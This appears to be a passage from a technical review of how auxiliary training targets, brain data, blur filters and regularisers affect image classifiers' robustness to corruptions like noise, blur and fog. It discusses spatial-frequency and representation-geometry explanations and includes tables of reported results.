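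Sun and colleagues' own method uses the rotation task differently. When a test image arrives, the network first trains on predicting that image's rotation, then classifies it. In the version that keeps learning from one test image to the next, the average error on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 was 20.4%, compared with 33.3% for joint training alone. Rotation prediction therefore seems much better for adapting to a corruption than for preparing for one in advance. However, the method trains on the corrupted images, so they are no longer unseen.

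*On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon, 2021) added rotation prediction to adversarial training. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 78.4% without the rotation task and 80.2% when the task used ordinary rotated images. It was 79.2% when the rotated images were also attacked, and 76.5% when the attacks were designed to fool both the class and rotation predictions, though this last version was the most robust to strong adversarial attacks.

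### Shape, or just more images?

Hendrycks and colleagues explain their result with a picture of a zebra. Under good conditions, a network may be able to identify a zebra from its stripes alone, but it can't use them to tell whether the animal is upside down. To predict the angle, it has to learn something about the animal's shape, which noise and blur should degrade less than fine texture.

The rotated copies may instead help by acting as extra training images. The shared layers process three additional versions of every photograph, and training on more varied images often helps by itself.

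However, this differs from ordinary data augmentation because, as *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) points out, the classification output is never trained on the rotated images. If the classifier had to ignore rotation, the shared layers would need separate features for telling the angles apart. Rotated copies also look nothing like noisy or foggy pictures, since a quarter turn moves the pixels without changing their values. Mintun and colleagues linked robustness to the resemblance between augmented and corrupted images, so augmentation is an unlikely explanation here.

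Two experiments tested rotation as plain augmentation, although neither reports the effect on robustness to corruptions. Kucer and colleagues found that it made adversarial training worse. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) measured its effect on shape bias, using pictures whose shape and texture conflict. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. Adding rotated images to a ResNet-50's training barely changed its shape bias, which was 19.4% with them and 19.5% without.

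Training a network to predict rotation increased its shape bias. The researchers trained networks only on rotation, froze the convolutional layers and trained new output layers to recognise objects. Shape bias was 32.3% for ResNet-50 and 47.0% for AlexNet, compared with 21.9% and 29.8% for the same networks trained on labels.

This supports the first half of the zebra argument, but less strongly than it appears from the percentages. ResNet-50 gave the correct shape for 13.5% of the pictures after training on labels and 14.2% after rotation training, while its texture answers fell from 48.2% to 29.8%. It mostly became worse at recognising texture rather than better at recognising shape, and its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was only 44.4%. A network that learns labels and rotation together may behave differently.

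The second half of the argument, that relying on shape makes a network robust, comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). In that study, networks trained on photographs repainted in other styles relied more on shape and were more robust to many distortions they had never trained on. Repainting is also a strong form of augmentation, so either the shape bias or the varied images could have caused the robustness.

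Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet categories, using ordinary photographs alone or together with altered versions. One kind of altered image was an edge map, a black-and-white outline drawing with no texture. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean images. The shape and texture columns give the number of shape and texture answers on 100 pictures where the two conflict.

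| Altered images used in training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy under corruption. The most robust network had a fairly weak preference for shape. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the varied styles caused the robustness and that shape bias was mostly a by-product. Their experiments show that making a network rely on shape is not enough to make it robust, though they did not test rotation prediction.

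Another of their experiments suggests a different way an auxiliary target could help. They took a network trained on ordinary photographs and used corrupted images to adjust only the scale and offset of its normalisation layers. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 77.3% under Gaussian blur and from 61.3% to 82.7% under speckle noise. The network evidently already had features that survive these corruptions but gave them too little weight. An auxiliary target might therefore help by shifting weight towards those features, without teaching the network anything new about shape.

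Other self-supervised tasks may work equally well. Kucer and colleagues found that adding rotation prediction to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 44.7% to 48.1%. Replacing rotation prediction with a jigsaw task, in which the network identifies how the pieces of an image were shuffled, gave 47.6%. Both tasks depend on how the parts of an object fit together, so this result is compatible with the shape explanation, though it concerns attacks rather than corruptions.

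Neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues ran a shuffled control, which would use the same rotated copies but label them with random angles. This control would help separate the effect of learning the correct angles from the effect of training on extra images.

### Depth from video

*Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training* (Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt, 2020) used depth as the auxiliary target. The main task was semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. A second output estimated each pixel's distance from the camera.

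The depth task needs no measured distances, only video. One network estimates the depth of each pixel, and another estimates how the camera moved between two frames. With both estimates, a program can shift the pixels of a neighbouring frame to reconstruct the current one. If the estimated depth of a parked car is wrong, the car ends up in the wrong place. For each pixel, the main part of the loss is

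0.425 × (1 − structural similarity) + 0.15 × colour difference

where structural similarity compares small patches of the real and reconstructed frames. The program does this for the previous and the next frame and keeps the smaller value, so that an object hidden in one of them does not count as an error.

The two tasks shared a ResNet-18 encoder, which had already trained on ImageNet. Klingner and colleagues mixed the two gradients where they entered the encoder:

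shared gradient = (1 − λ) × depth gradient + λ × segmentation gradient

They mainly used λ = 0.1, which gives the depth gradient nine times the weight of the segmentation gradient. The segmentation task used 2,975 labelled images from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The depth task used 28,937 video frames from KITTI, another driving dataset. Training included random changes in brightness, contrast and colour, but no noise.

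Segmentation quality is the overlap between the predicted and correct regions for each category, divided by their combined area and averaged over categories. On clean images it rose from 63.5% to 67.4%. To separate robustness from this general improvement, the researchers measured how much of its clean score each network kept on altered images.

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale is slightly weaker than the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. The network trained on both tasks kept 28.0% of its clean score under this noise, compared with 18.4% for the network trained on segmentation alone. Results for salt-and-pepper noise were similar. Under a one-step adversarial attack that changed each pixel value by 8, the network trained on both tasks kept 31.9%, compared with 9.6% for segmentation alone.

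These gains may not come from the depth task alone, because it also brought in about ten times as many images, from different streets and cameras. The results at λ = 1 suggest that the extra images mattered. At that setting the depth task does not contribute to the encoder's gradient, yet segmentation of clean images was still better than with the segmentation task alone. The KITTI images still passed through the encoder and changed its batch normalisation statistics. Klingner and colleagues therefore attribute at least part of the benefit to the variety of the data.

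A follow-up experiment tested this more directly by training the depth task on Cityscapes video, so that both tasks used the same kind of scene. Robustness still improved under weak noise, but under strong noise it was no better than with segmentation alone, and sometimes worse. Against the one-step attack, the best network trained with Cityscapes video kept 21.8% of its clean score, compared with 33.4% for the best network trained with KITTI video, so about half of the protection against this attack remained without the second dataset.

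### Other combinations of tasks

In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found on two datasets that networks trained on several tasks were harder to attack on individual tasks. They argue that networks are vulnerable partly because they learn too few tasks. The same may not hold for noise, since robustness to attacks and robustness to noise responded differently in the depth experiments.

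*Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* found little benefit from training on several tasks when images were corrupted. The researchers trained networks on one or several tasks, froze the shared layers and retrained the output layers on corrupted images. Over three runs, they saw only a "minor indication" that features learned from several tasks worked better, with a slight advantage for depth estimation. This test is easier than one with unseen corruptions because the output layers were trained on the corrupted images. If training on several tasks produced much more robust features, the advantage should have been clearer.

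### Contrastive learning and hidden patches

Contrastive learning, another common self-supervised method, is usually a poor test of whether clean images are enough. SimCLR, for example, makes two altered views of each photograph, using changes including random crops, strong colour distortion and Gaussian blur, and trains the network to represent them similarly. The network is therefore directly trained to represent blurred and sharper versions of a picture similarly. Gaussian blur is one of the benchmark's extra corruptions, and colour distortion overlaps with its brightness, contrast and saturation corruptions. Training with colour changes can also improve robustness to corruptions that look unrelated, as it did for noise in the PRIME experiments.

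*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* shows that comparing self-supervised networks with networks trained on labels can mislead if the comparison ignores these alterations. A ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for an ordinary network trained on labels. But a network trained on labels with SimCLR's alterations had a shape bias of 40.4%. An older method called Exemplar also learns to represent altered copies of an image similarly, but uses only crops and conversion to greyscale. Its shape bias was 14.4%, below that of the ordinary network. The alterations seem to matter more for shape bias than the self-supervised target does.

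*On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) likewise found that most self-supervised networks rely heavily on texture. SimCLR relied on it less but still classified images by texture in about 60% of cases, much like one of the networks trained on labels. These studies measured shape bias, which is a poor guide to corruption robustness, but any test of contrastive learning on corrupted images needs the same control, a comparison network trained on the same blurred and recoloured pictures.

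Masked-image prediction trains a network to fill in hidden patches of a photograph from the rest, without using blur or colour changes. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) tested a network trained this way and then fine-tuned to classify ImageNet photographs. The network remained accurate under blur and with important parts of the image covered, and it was also robust to the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C. It did much worse on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of objects, and on the difficult natural photographs of ImageNet-A.

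The network trained on images with hidden patches, so its robustness to covered images is not surprising. Its robustness to noise, blur and fog is more interesting, because these corruptions don't resemble missing patches. To attribute that robustness to the masked-image target, researchers would need to compare the network with one of the same design and size, trained on the same photographs with labels alone. To separate the effect of the target from that of the hidden patches, they would also need a network trained to classify partly hidden photographs without filling them in.

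## Which corruptions benefit, and whether spatial frequency explains the pattern

The auxiliary targets in these experiments have little in common, but many of the gains are on the same corruptions. The table gives the change in accuracy for each group of corruptions, in percentage points. A dash means there is no separate result for that group. The third column shows how distortions could have influenced the targets.

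| Target | Training images | Exposure through the target | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey V1 responses (Safarani and colleagues) | Grey Tiny ImageNet | Animals' experience | Up | Up | No gain | Up on average, worst on contrast |
| Responses estimated from the Oracle (Safarani and colleagues) | Grey Tiny ImageNet | The test corruptions | All groups together: near the Oracle on most corruptions | – | – | – |
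| Robust teacher's similarities (Pogoncheff and Beyeler) | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 15 related corruptions | All groups together: up | – | – | – |
| Mouse V1 similarities (Li and colleagues) | Grey CIFAR-10 | Animals' experience | Largest gain | Less than noise | Less than noise | Less than noise |
| Thresholded pixel similarities (Attias and colleagues) | Grey CIFAR-10 | None | Largest gain | Smaller gain | Smaller gain | Smaller gain |
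| Monkey V1, V4 and IT, VICReg loss (Jain and colleagues) | CIFAR-100 | Animals' experience | Not significant | Not significant | Fog and frost up | Contrast and saturation up |
| Monkey IT, DCCA loss (Jain and colleagues) | CIFAR-100 | Animals' experience | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant | Pixelation and JPEG up |
| Monkey IT responses (Djambazovska) | ImageNet | Animals' experience | Down | – | – | Elastic up |
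| Rotation (Hendrycks and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | None | Gaussian +11.6 | Glass +11.4 | Frost +4.2 | Contrast +8.9, JPEG slightly down |
| Rotation, group norm. (Sun and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | None | Gaussian +1.1 | Glass +3.2 | Frost +1.9 | Contrast −0.3, JPEG +1.1 |
| Rotation, batch norm. (Sun and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | None | Gaussian −6.8 | Glass −0.8 | Frost −0.5 | Contrast +10.6, JPEG −0.2 |
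| Depth (Klingner and colleagues) | Street scenes | None | Up under weak noise | – | – | – |

Accuracy improves most consistently under noise. Targets as different as monkey V1 responses, pixel similarities and depth all raised it. This may be partly because ordinary networks do so badly on noise that they have the most room to improve. However, noise accuracy fell in Djambazovska's main network and in the rotation experiment with batch normalisation.

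The benefit is doubtful for fog, snow and low contrast. Contrast belongs to the digital group but behaves more like fog, since training on Gaussian noise or adversarial images tends to lower accuracy on both. The monkey V1 network did poorly on contrast, which its average over the digital group doesn't show. A few targets did help, notably rotation (on contrast and frost) and the VICReg loss (on contrast, fog and frost).

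### Noise in high frequencies, fog in low ones

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) proposed an explanation based on spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies forming the broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies forming fine texture and sharp edges. Low frequencies dominate natural photographs. A photograph's power falls roughly with the square of the frequency, a standard approximation used in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026).

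Gaussian noise has the same average power at every frequency, while a photograph has less power at higher frequencies, so the noise damages fine detail far more than coarse structure. If the noise has 1% of the photograph's power at 2 cycles per image (waves that repeat twice across the picture), it is as strong as the photograph at 20 cycles and four times as strong at 40. A network that relies on coarse structure should therefore tolerate noise well. It should also tolerate blur, which removes fine detail but leaves coarse structure almost intact. Fog adds brightness that varies slowly across the picture, so it interferes mainly with coarse structure.

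To measure this, Yin and colleagues subtracted each clean image x from its corrupted version C(x) and calculated how much of the difference lay outside the lowest frequencies:

high-frequency share = ‖H(C(x) − x)‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖²

where H is a filter that removes the lowest frequencies. Noise had a high share, while fog and contrast changes had low ones.

Low and high spatial frequencies are both useful for classification, so the labels alone do not determine which a network uses. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered photographs. Accuracy was above 30% with only low frequencies, which left blobs of colour, and about 50% with only high frequencies, which left fine detail that people could barely make out. A change in training could therefore shift a network from one to the other.

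They found such a shift after training on Gaussian noise and after adversarial training. They added wave patterns of equal total size to CIFAR-10 images, one at a time, and recorded the error rate for each frequency. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The two robust networks did much better at high frequencies and slightly worse at the lowest. When noise was restricted to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either robust network.

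A more direct test put a fixed low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, in front of the network. This improved accuracy under noise and blur but reduced it under fog and low contrast. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 83%, the same as with Gaussian noise training and slightly above the 81% of adversarial training. The filter therefore reproduced much of the pattern of gains and losses without noisy or attacked images. The trade-off is avoidable, since AutoAugment, which mixes many operations, improved accuracy on nearly all the corruptions and averaged 86%.

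Low contrast fits the account less neatly than fog does. Reducing the contrast moves every pixel value x towards the image's mean m:

x′ = m + a(x − m), with a between 0 and 1

Lowering the contrast changes the image by −(1 − a)(x − m), a faint negative of the photograph. Most of the change's energy is at low frequencies because most of the photograph's energy is there, but every frequency loses the same proportion of its strength. A network trained to withstand noise may do badly on low-contrast images for a reason other than spatial frequency, perhaps because it has learned to ignore weak variations, and all variations in these images are weak.

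Yin and colleagues also found a case in which predictions based on frequency were wrong. They trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves but less accurate on real fog images. Fog's spatial structure depends on how its waves line up as well as on how strong they are. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) adds that randomly changing the low frequencies destroys the natural statistics of the image, since those frequencies dominate it. Robustness is therefore harder to obtain at low frequencies than at high ones, where a network can ignore the affected frequencies.

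### Frequency preferences of networks trained on brain data

Yin and colleagues trained their robust networks on altered images. In 2023, Li and colleagues asked whether brain data produce the same shift when all the training images are clean. They examined the ResNet-18 trained on similarities in mouse neural responses and the VGG-19 trained on monkey V1 responses.

They first regrouped the 15 standard corruptions by frequency:

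- The high-frequency group contains the three types of noise.
- The middle group contains the four blurs, elastic transformation, JPEG compression and pixelation.
- The low-frequency group contains snow, frost, fog, brightness and contrast.

Both brain-trained networks gained most on the high-frequency group, as the spatial-frequency account predicts. Grouping by frequency also puts the contrast and fog corruptions together, which makes the pattern easier to see than under the usual division into weather and digital corruptions.

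Li and colleagues measured a network's reliance on low frequencies more directly with hybrid images, each made from two photographs of different categories. They combined the frequencies below a chosen mixing frequency from one photograph with the frequencies above it from the other. If the first shows a cat and the second a truck, the hybrid is mostly truck at a low mixing frequency and mostly cat at a high one. At some point in between, the network is equally likely to choose either label. A network with a lower crossover needs less of the cat's spectrum to label the picture a cat, so it relies more on low frequencies.

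| Network | Crossover, baseline | Crossover, brain-trained |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, mouse similarities | 0.528 | 0.371 |
| VGG-19, monkey V1 responses | 0.426 | 0.376 |

The frequencies are fractions of the highest frequency the image can contain. For the 32-pixel images used with the mouse data, that maximum is 16 cycles per image, so the crossover moved from about 8.4 to 5.9 cycles. At a mixing frequency of 0.45, the baseline ResNet would usually favour the photograph that supplied the fine detail, and the mouse-trained one would favour the one that supplied the coarse structure.

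The monkey data caused a much smaller shift than the mouse data, and a second measure gave the same ranking. For this measure, Li and colleagues found the smallest adversarial change that fooled each network and calculated the frequency below which half of the change's power lay. Training on mouse data lowered this frequency from 0.442 to 0.316. Training on monkey data lowered it only from 0.316 to 0.306, a difference well within the variation between images.

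The difference between the animals is plausible, because neurons in mouse V1 prefer about 0.04 cycles per degree of visual angle and those in monkey V1 about 2.43. Li and colleagues converted these to 2.7 and 16.3 cycles per image, based on the size of the photographs in each experiment. Mouse V1 therefore represents mainly the coarse layout of a photograph, while monkey V1 also represents much finer structure. Li and colleagues suggest that monkey V1 encodes other robust features too, and point to the greater emphasis on salient regions that Safarani and colleagues found.

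This also fits the finding that pixel similarities work as a substitute for mouse data, since photographs with similar pixels share their low-frequency structure. Any target that depends mainly on pixel similarity should push a network towards using low frequencies, whether the target comes from mouse data or a simple computation.

Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, made the comparison in the opposite direction. They showed small striped patches of different frequencies to ordinary and adversarially trained networks and recorded which frequency each unit responded to most. Fewer units in the robust networks preferred high frequencies, which brought these networks closer to macaque V1. The match score rose from 0.76 to 0.82 for ResNet-50, but only from 0.77 to 0.79 for ResNet-18, less than the variation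 between repeated measurements. Many units in the robust networks still preferred high frequencies.

These comparisons show that low-frequency preference and robustness often occur together. To show that the preference causes the robustness, researchers have to create the preference by other means.

### Blurring images before classification

Li and colleagues created the preference by attaching a fixed layer to the front of a ResNet-18 that blurred every image, in training and in testing. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of s pixels multiplies a wave of f cycles per pixel by

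exp(−2π²s²f²)

They used a blur with s = 1.5. On a 32-pixel image, a wave with two cycles across the picture keeps about 84% of its strength, compared with 50% for four cycles and 6% for eight. Independent pixel noise falls to about 1/(2s√π), or 19%, of its original standard deviation. The blur doesn't restore lost contrast, and it leaves most of a smooth fog in place.

This network and a second one, whose first layer kept only the 512 strongest principal components of the images, were more accurate on CIFAR-10-C than the ordinary baselines. In photographs, those components are mostly low-frequency patterns. Simple filtering gave some of the robustness that other methods get from brain data, distorted images or attacks, but it lowered clean accuracy to about 90%. The blurred network's accuracy under noise is evidence of robustness to unseen corruptions, but its accuracy under blur is not,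 because it had effectively trained on blurred images.

Geirhos and colleagues' network, trained on low-pass filtered photographs, was close to chance under noise. Li and colleagues' network probably did better because its blur layer removes most of the noise before classification begins. Geirhos and colleagues' network had no such filter, so it learned to classify blurred pictures and then had to process unfiltered noise. Training on blurred pictures therefore does not necessarily give a network a lasting bias towards low frequencies.

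Li and colleagues varied the blur parameter s from 1 to 3 pixels and found that accuracy under corruption peaked at an intermediate value. When they plotted accuracy against the hybrid-image crossover, most of the other CIFAR-10 networks lay close to the curve traced by the blurred ones. The networks trained specifically for corruption robustness lay farther from it because they were more robust than their frequency preference would predict, so their training must also have improved robustness in some other way.

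The frequency explanation is weaker for ImageNet, where networks lay further from the curve. Two adversarially trained networks had a lower crossover than the baseline but were less accurate on ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues attribute this to the networks' low accuracy on clean images. They also suggest that some robust features of larger images may not be low-frequency. This seems likely, since a 224-pixel photograph can contain fine detail that survives moderate corruption. The ImageNet blur networks also started from a trained ResNet-50 instead of from scratch, which may have kept their frequency bias closer to that of the original network.

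VOneNet, introduced in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020), uses a more elaborate filter. It replaces the first block of a standard network with a fixed model of monkey V1. The model filters the image with striped patterns of many sizes and orientations, applies two kinds of response found in V1 cells, and adds random variation like that of real neurons. VOneNet has no auxiliary target, but it borrows from V1, as Safarani and colleagues' network does, and has a similar weakness. Dapello and colleagues report moderate improvements on noise, blur and digital corruptions, but not on weather. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 38.8% to 40.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.7%.

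The V1 model is built from separate parts, so the team could remove them one at a time. The table shows the change in percentage points relative to the complete VOneNet.

| Part removed | Corrupted images | Attacked images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency filters | +1.9 | −3.8 | −4.7 |
| Low-frequency filters | −0.7 | −1.6 | +0.1 |
| Simple cells | −4.8 | −2.0 | −2.1 |
| Random variation | +1.5 | −30.6 | +2.6 |

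Removing the high-frequency filters helped most with noise and blur, as Yin and colleagues' account predicts, but it also made the network easier to attack. Removing the random variation affected robustness to corruptions and robustness to attacks even more unequally. Evidently, the two kinds of robustness can depend on different parts of a network and can change in opposite directions.

Wolff and colleagues applied blur only at test time, and to a much stronger model. They tested a version of CLIP trained on two billion captioned web images, using 17 sets of distorted or stylised pictures that people had also classified after a brief look. Many of the sets came from Geirhos and colleagues' experiments.

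| Classifier | Accuracy on distorted images | Shape bias | Agreement with people's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 78% | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| CLIP, images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 75% | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| CLIP, blurred images (2.5 pixels) | 72% | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| People | 72% | 0.96 | 0.43 |

The last column measures how often a classifier and a person are right and wrong on the same pictures, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Blurring the pictures made the model's errors much more like people's and raised its shape bias to the human level, but lowered its accuracy by six points. According to Wolff and colleagues, the match is closer because the human eye and early visual system also filter out fine detail when a picture appears only briefly.

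Fine detail apparently helps a model that already copes well with distortions more than it harms it. Training the model with the filter might have reduced the loss of robustness, as in Li and colleagues' experiment. Still, a preference for low frequencies made this model more human-like but less robust, although researchers often expect those two properties to occur together.

### Imposing the shift during training

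Shao and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of cause and effect in their study of networks trained on human fMRI data. They tested two candidate frequency ranges, the lowest frequencies (below 3.5 cycles per image) and a middle range called the human channel, which Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) identified in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*.

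Subramanian and colleagues asked 14 people to recognise objects in grey, low-contrast photographs with noise added in one frequency band at a time. If noise in a band makes recognition much harder, people must need the information there. They relied mainly on a band one octave (a doubling of frequency) wide, from roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image. The 76 networks tested had bands two to four times as wide, so noise that people could ignore still caused the networks to make errors. Adversarial training made the networks more robust to attacks but widened their bands further. If this narrow band makes human vision robust, blur might help networks because it removes frequencies above the band, rather than because low frequencies are valuable in themselves.

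Shao and colleagues measured the spectrum of successful adversarial attacks to see which frequencies their networks relied on. An attack with a limited budget should concentrate on the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. In networks trained on later brain regions, sensitivity had shifted towards both candidate ranges, the human channel and the lowest frequencies, and away from the highest frequencies. Across the networks, the rank correlation between a shift towards a range and adversarial robustness was 0.98 for the human channel, 0.87 for the lowest frequencies and −0.81 for the highest octave (56 to 112 cycles).

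They then trained new ResNet-18 networks without brain data and used phase scrambling to impose the shifts directly. Phase scrambling keeps each wave in an image at the same strength but moves it to a random position, which destroys the shapes the waves form. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled everything outside a chosen range of spatial frequencies, so that only that range held useful information.

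| Frequencies left intact | Adversarial robustness compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Human channel | Lower, and lower still with more scrambled images |
| Low frequencies (three versions) | About equal or slightly higher |
| Human channel in some images, lowest frequencies in others | Lower |

Attacks on the new networks showed that they relied more on the chosen frequency ranges, as intended. The low-frequency networks shifted much further than the brain-trained ones but gained less robustness. Shao and colleagues conclude that a change in frequency preference is mostly a by-product of learning a more brain-like representation. The human channel shows that even a near-perfect correlation can mislead, because imposing that preference did harm.

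This is strong evidence against frequency as the main cause of these networks' adversarial robustness, but it does not settle the question for corruptions. Shao and colleagues tested only adversarial attacks, which changed no pixel value by more than 7/255, and the VOneNet experiments show that removing high-frequency filters can make a network more robust to corruptions and less robust to attacks. A low-frequency preference could therefore explain much of the gain under pixel noise even if it explains little of the gain against attacks. Testing the same networks on ImageNet-C would help, though the scrambled training images are themselves distorted, so any gain could also come from augmentation.

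How the preference is imposed may also matter. Shao and colleagues changed the training images but not the network's design. They also tried training on ordinary filtered images, which gave no advantage. Li and colleagues' blur layer filters every image the network processes, in both training and testing. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that such built-in constraints might be necessary, but point out that a blur layer also alters the gradients that attacks use, which makes its adversarial robustness hard to interpret. Results on noise or fog don't have this problem.

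As an alternative, Shao and colleagues propose that robustness comes from the geometry of the representation, meaning how images are arranged relative to one another in a network's feature space. Suppose the centres of two categories are 10 units apart, with the boundary halfway between them. If every image lies within 3 units of its category's centre, a change of just over 2 units can push one across the boundary, but if every image lies within 1 unit, the change must exceed 4 units. The network with tighter clusters is therefore more robust whatever the frequency of the corruption, provided that a given corruption moves the features by the same amount in both networks.

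Some evidence supports this idea. Their earlier study found that brain-trained networks form more compact categories that are easier to separate, and that imposing only the coarse geometry of human brain responses reproduced the general pattern of adversarial robustness. The new study compared the distances between 1,000 images in each network with the distances between the brain's responses to the same images. Most of the frequency-shifted networks were no more similar to the brain than the baseline was, while the brain-trained networks were much more similar to V1 and V4.

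The geometry and frequency explanations are compatible. Li and colleagues' mouse target describes geometry, since it specifies which images should be close together, and training on it also shifted the network towards low frequencies. But the predictions differ for fog. A shift to low frequencies should help little or do harm, whereas more compact categories should help with fog as well as noise.

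### Regularisers without an auxiliary target

A network can also come to prefer low frequencies without brain data or filters. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, showed how weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, can have this effect. In a simplified convolutional network without non-linear steps, each layer multiplies every frequency by a weight of its own. To give one frequency an overall strength v through L layers, the cheapest choice is to use the same weight, v^(1/L), in each. The total penalty is then proportional to

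L × v^(2/L)

With one layer, the penalty for a strength of 0.01 is only 0.01% of the penalty for a strength of 1. With four layers, it is 10%. Deep networks therefore face a relatively large penalty for even slight sensitivity to a frequency, and training keeps that sensitivity only where it reduces the classification loss enough. Since low frequencies dominate photographs, sensitivity to them is the most likely to remain. Godfrey and colleagues confirmed the main predictions in ordinary non-linear networks. Sensitivity followed the frequencies of the training images, more closely in deeper networks and with stronger weight decay.

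Lu (2025), in *Frequency Regularization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay to test how this affects robustness. During training, the high-frequency energy of the first layer's filters grew to about 5.5 times its initial value without weight decay and 2.4 times with it. The network with weight decay was more accurate on clean images (94.5% versus 92.0%) and more than six points more accurate on blurred, low-resolution images.

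Under Gaussian noise, however, the network with weight decay lost accuracy faster than the one without it, which is the opposite of what the simple frequency account predicts. Lu suggests that the network had become too specialised in clean, smooth images, and that Gaussian noise affects low frequencies as well as high ones. The first layer's filters may also be a poor measure of what the whole network relies on, which a hybrid-image test could check. Weight decay cannot explain the benefit of the monkey data, because Safarani and colleagues used the same weight decay for all their networks.

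Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs through Weight Similarity*, tested a regulariser that imitates the layout of the brain, where neighbouring cells tend to respond to similar things. They arranged the 121 units of a late layer in an 11 × 11 grid and added a second loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ × average difference between the incoming weights of neighbouring units

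This method adds a second loss, as training with an auxiliary target does, but that loss contains no information about any image. The experiments compared the method with a version that made the activations of neighbouring units similar instead, and with an ordinary network. They used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images with three kinds of noise.

Networks with similar weights generally tolerated noisy digits better than those with similar activations, but on CIFAR-10 they did so only under strong noise. They matched or beat the ordinary network only at the highest setting of λ, and moderate settings lowered clean accuracy by up to three points. The experiment did not include blur, fog or contrast, or measure frequency preferences. It is mainly relevant as a control, since it shows that a second loss can sometimes improve tolerance of noise without any target.

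### Gains under fog and low contrast

Improvements on fog, frost or contrast are the hardest results to explain by a shift to low frequencies. With the VICReg loss, Jain and colleagues' network improved on all three but not significantly on noise. In the rotation experiment with batch normalisation, accuracy rose under the contrast corruption but fell under noise. Both patterns are roughly the reverse of the one Yin and colleagues described, so these networks may have shifted towards high frequencies. That would be surprising for rotation, which is supposed to teach a network about overall shape.

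Hendrycks and colleagues' rotation network is a stronger exception because it improved on both Gaussian noise and contrast. A shift in frequency preference, in either direction, should help with one and hurt the other. Training on images that vary in many ways, as PRIME and AutoAugment do, can improve a network on both kinds of corruption, but the rotation network's classifier trained only on ordinary upright images. If the result is correct, the rotation task must have improved something besides frequency preference. The experiment is especially worth repeating because there are doubts about its published figures.

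The type of normalisation may explain part of the gain on contrast. Group normalisation should partly cancel a uniform loss of contrast, because it computes its statistics from the current image alone. Batch normalisation uses fixed statistics from the training images at test time, so the activations for a low-contrast image stay weak. This leaves more error for an auxiliary task to reduce. Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation, since rotation prediction helped with contrast only under batch normalisation.

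Hybrid images offer an easy way to test these explanations. Researchers could measure the crossover in the rotation and VICReg networks, their baselines and, for VICReg, the network trained on shuffled brain data. If the crossover rises where contrast and fog improve, the frequency account would explain these cases too. If it stays the same, the gains must come from something else, such as normalisation or the geometry of the representation.
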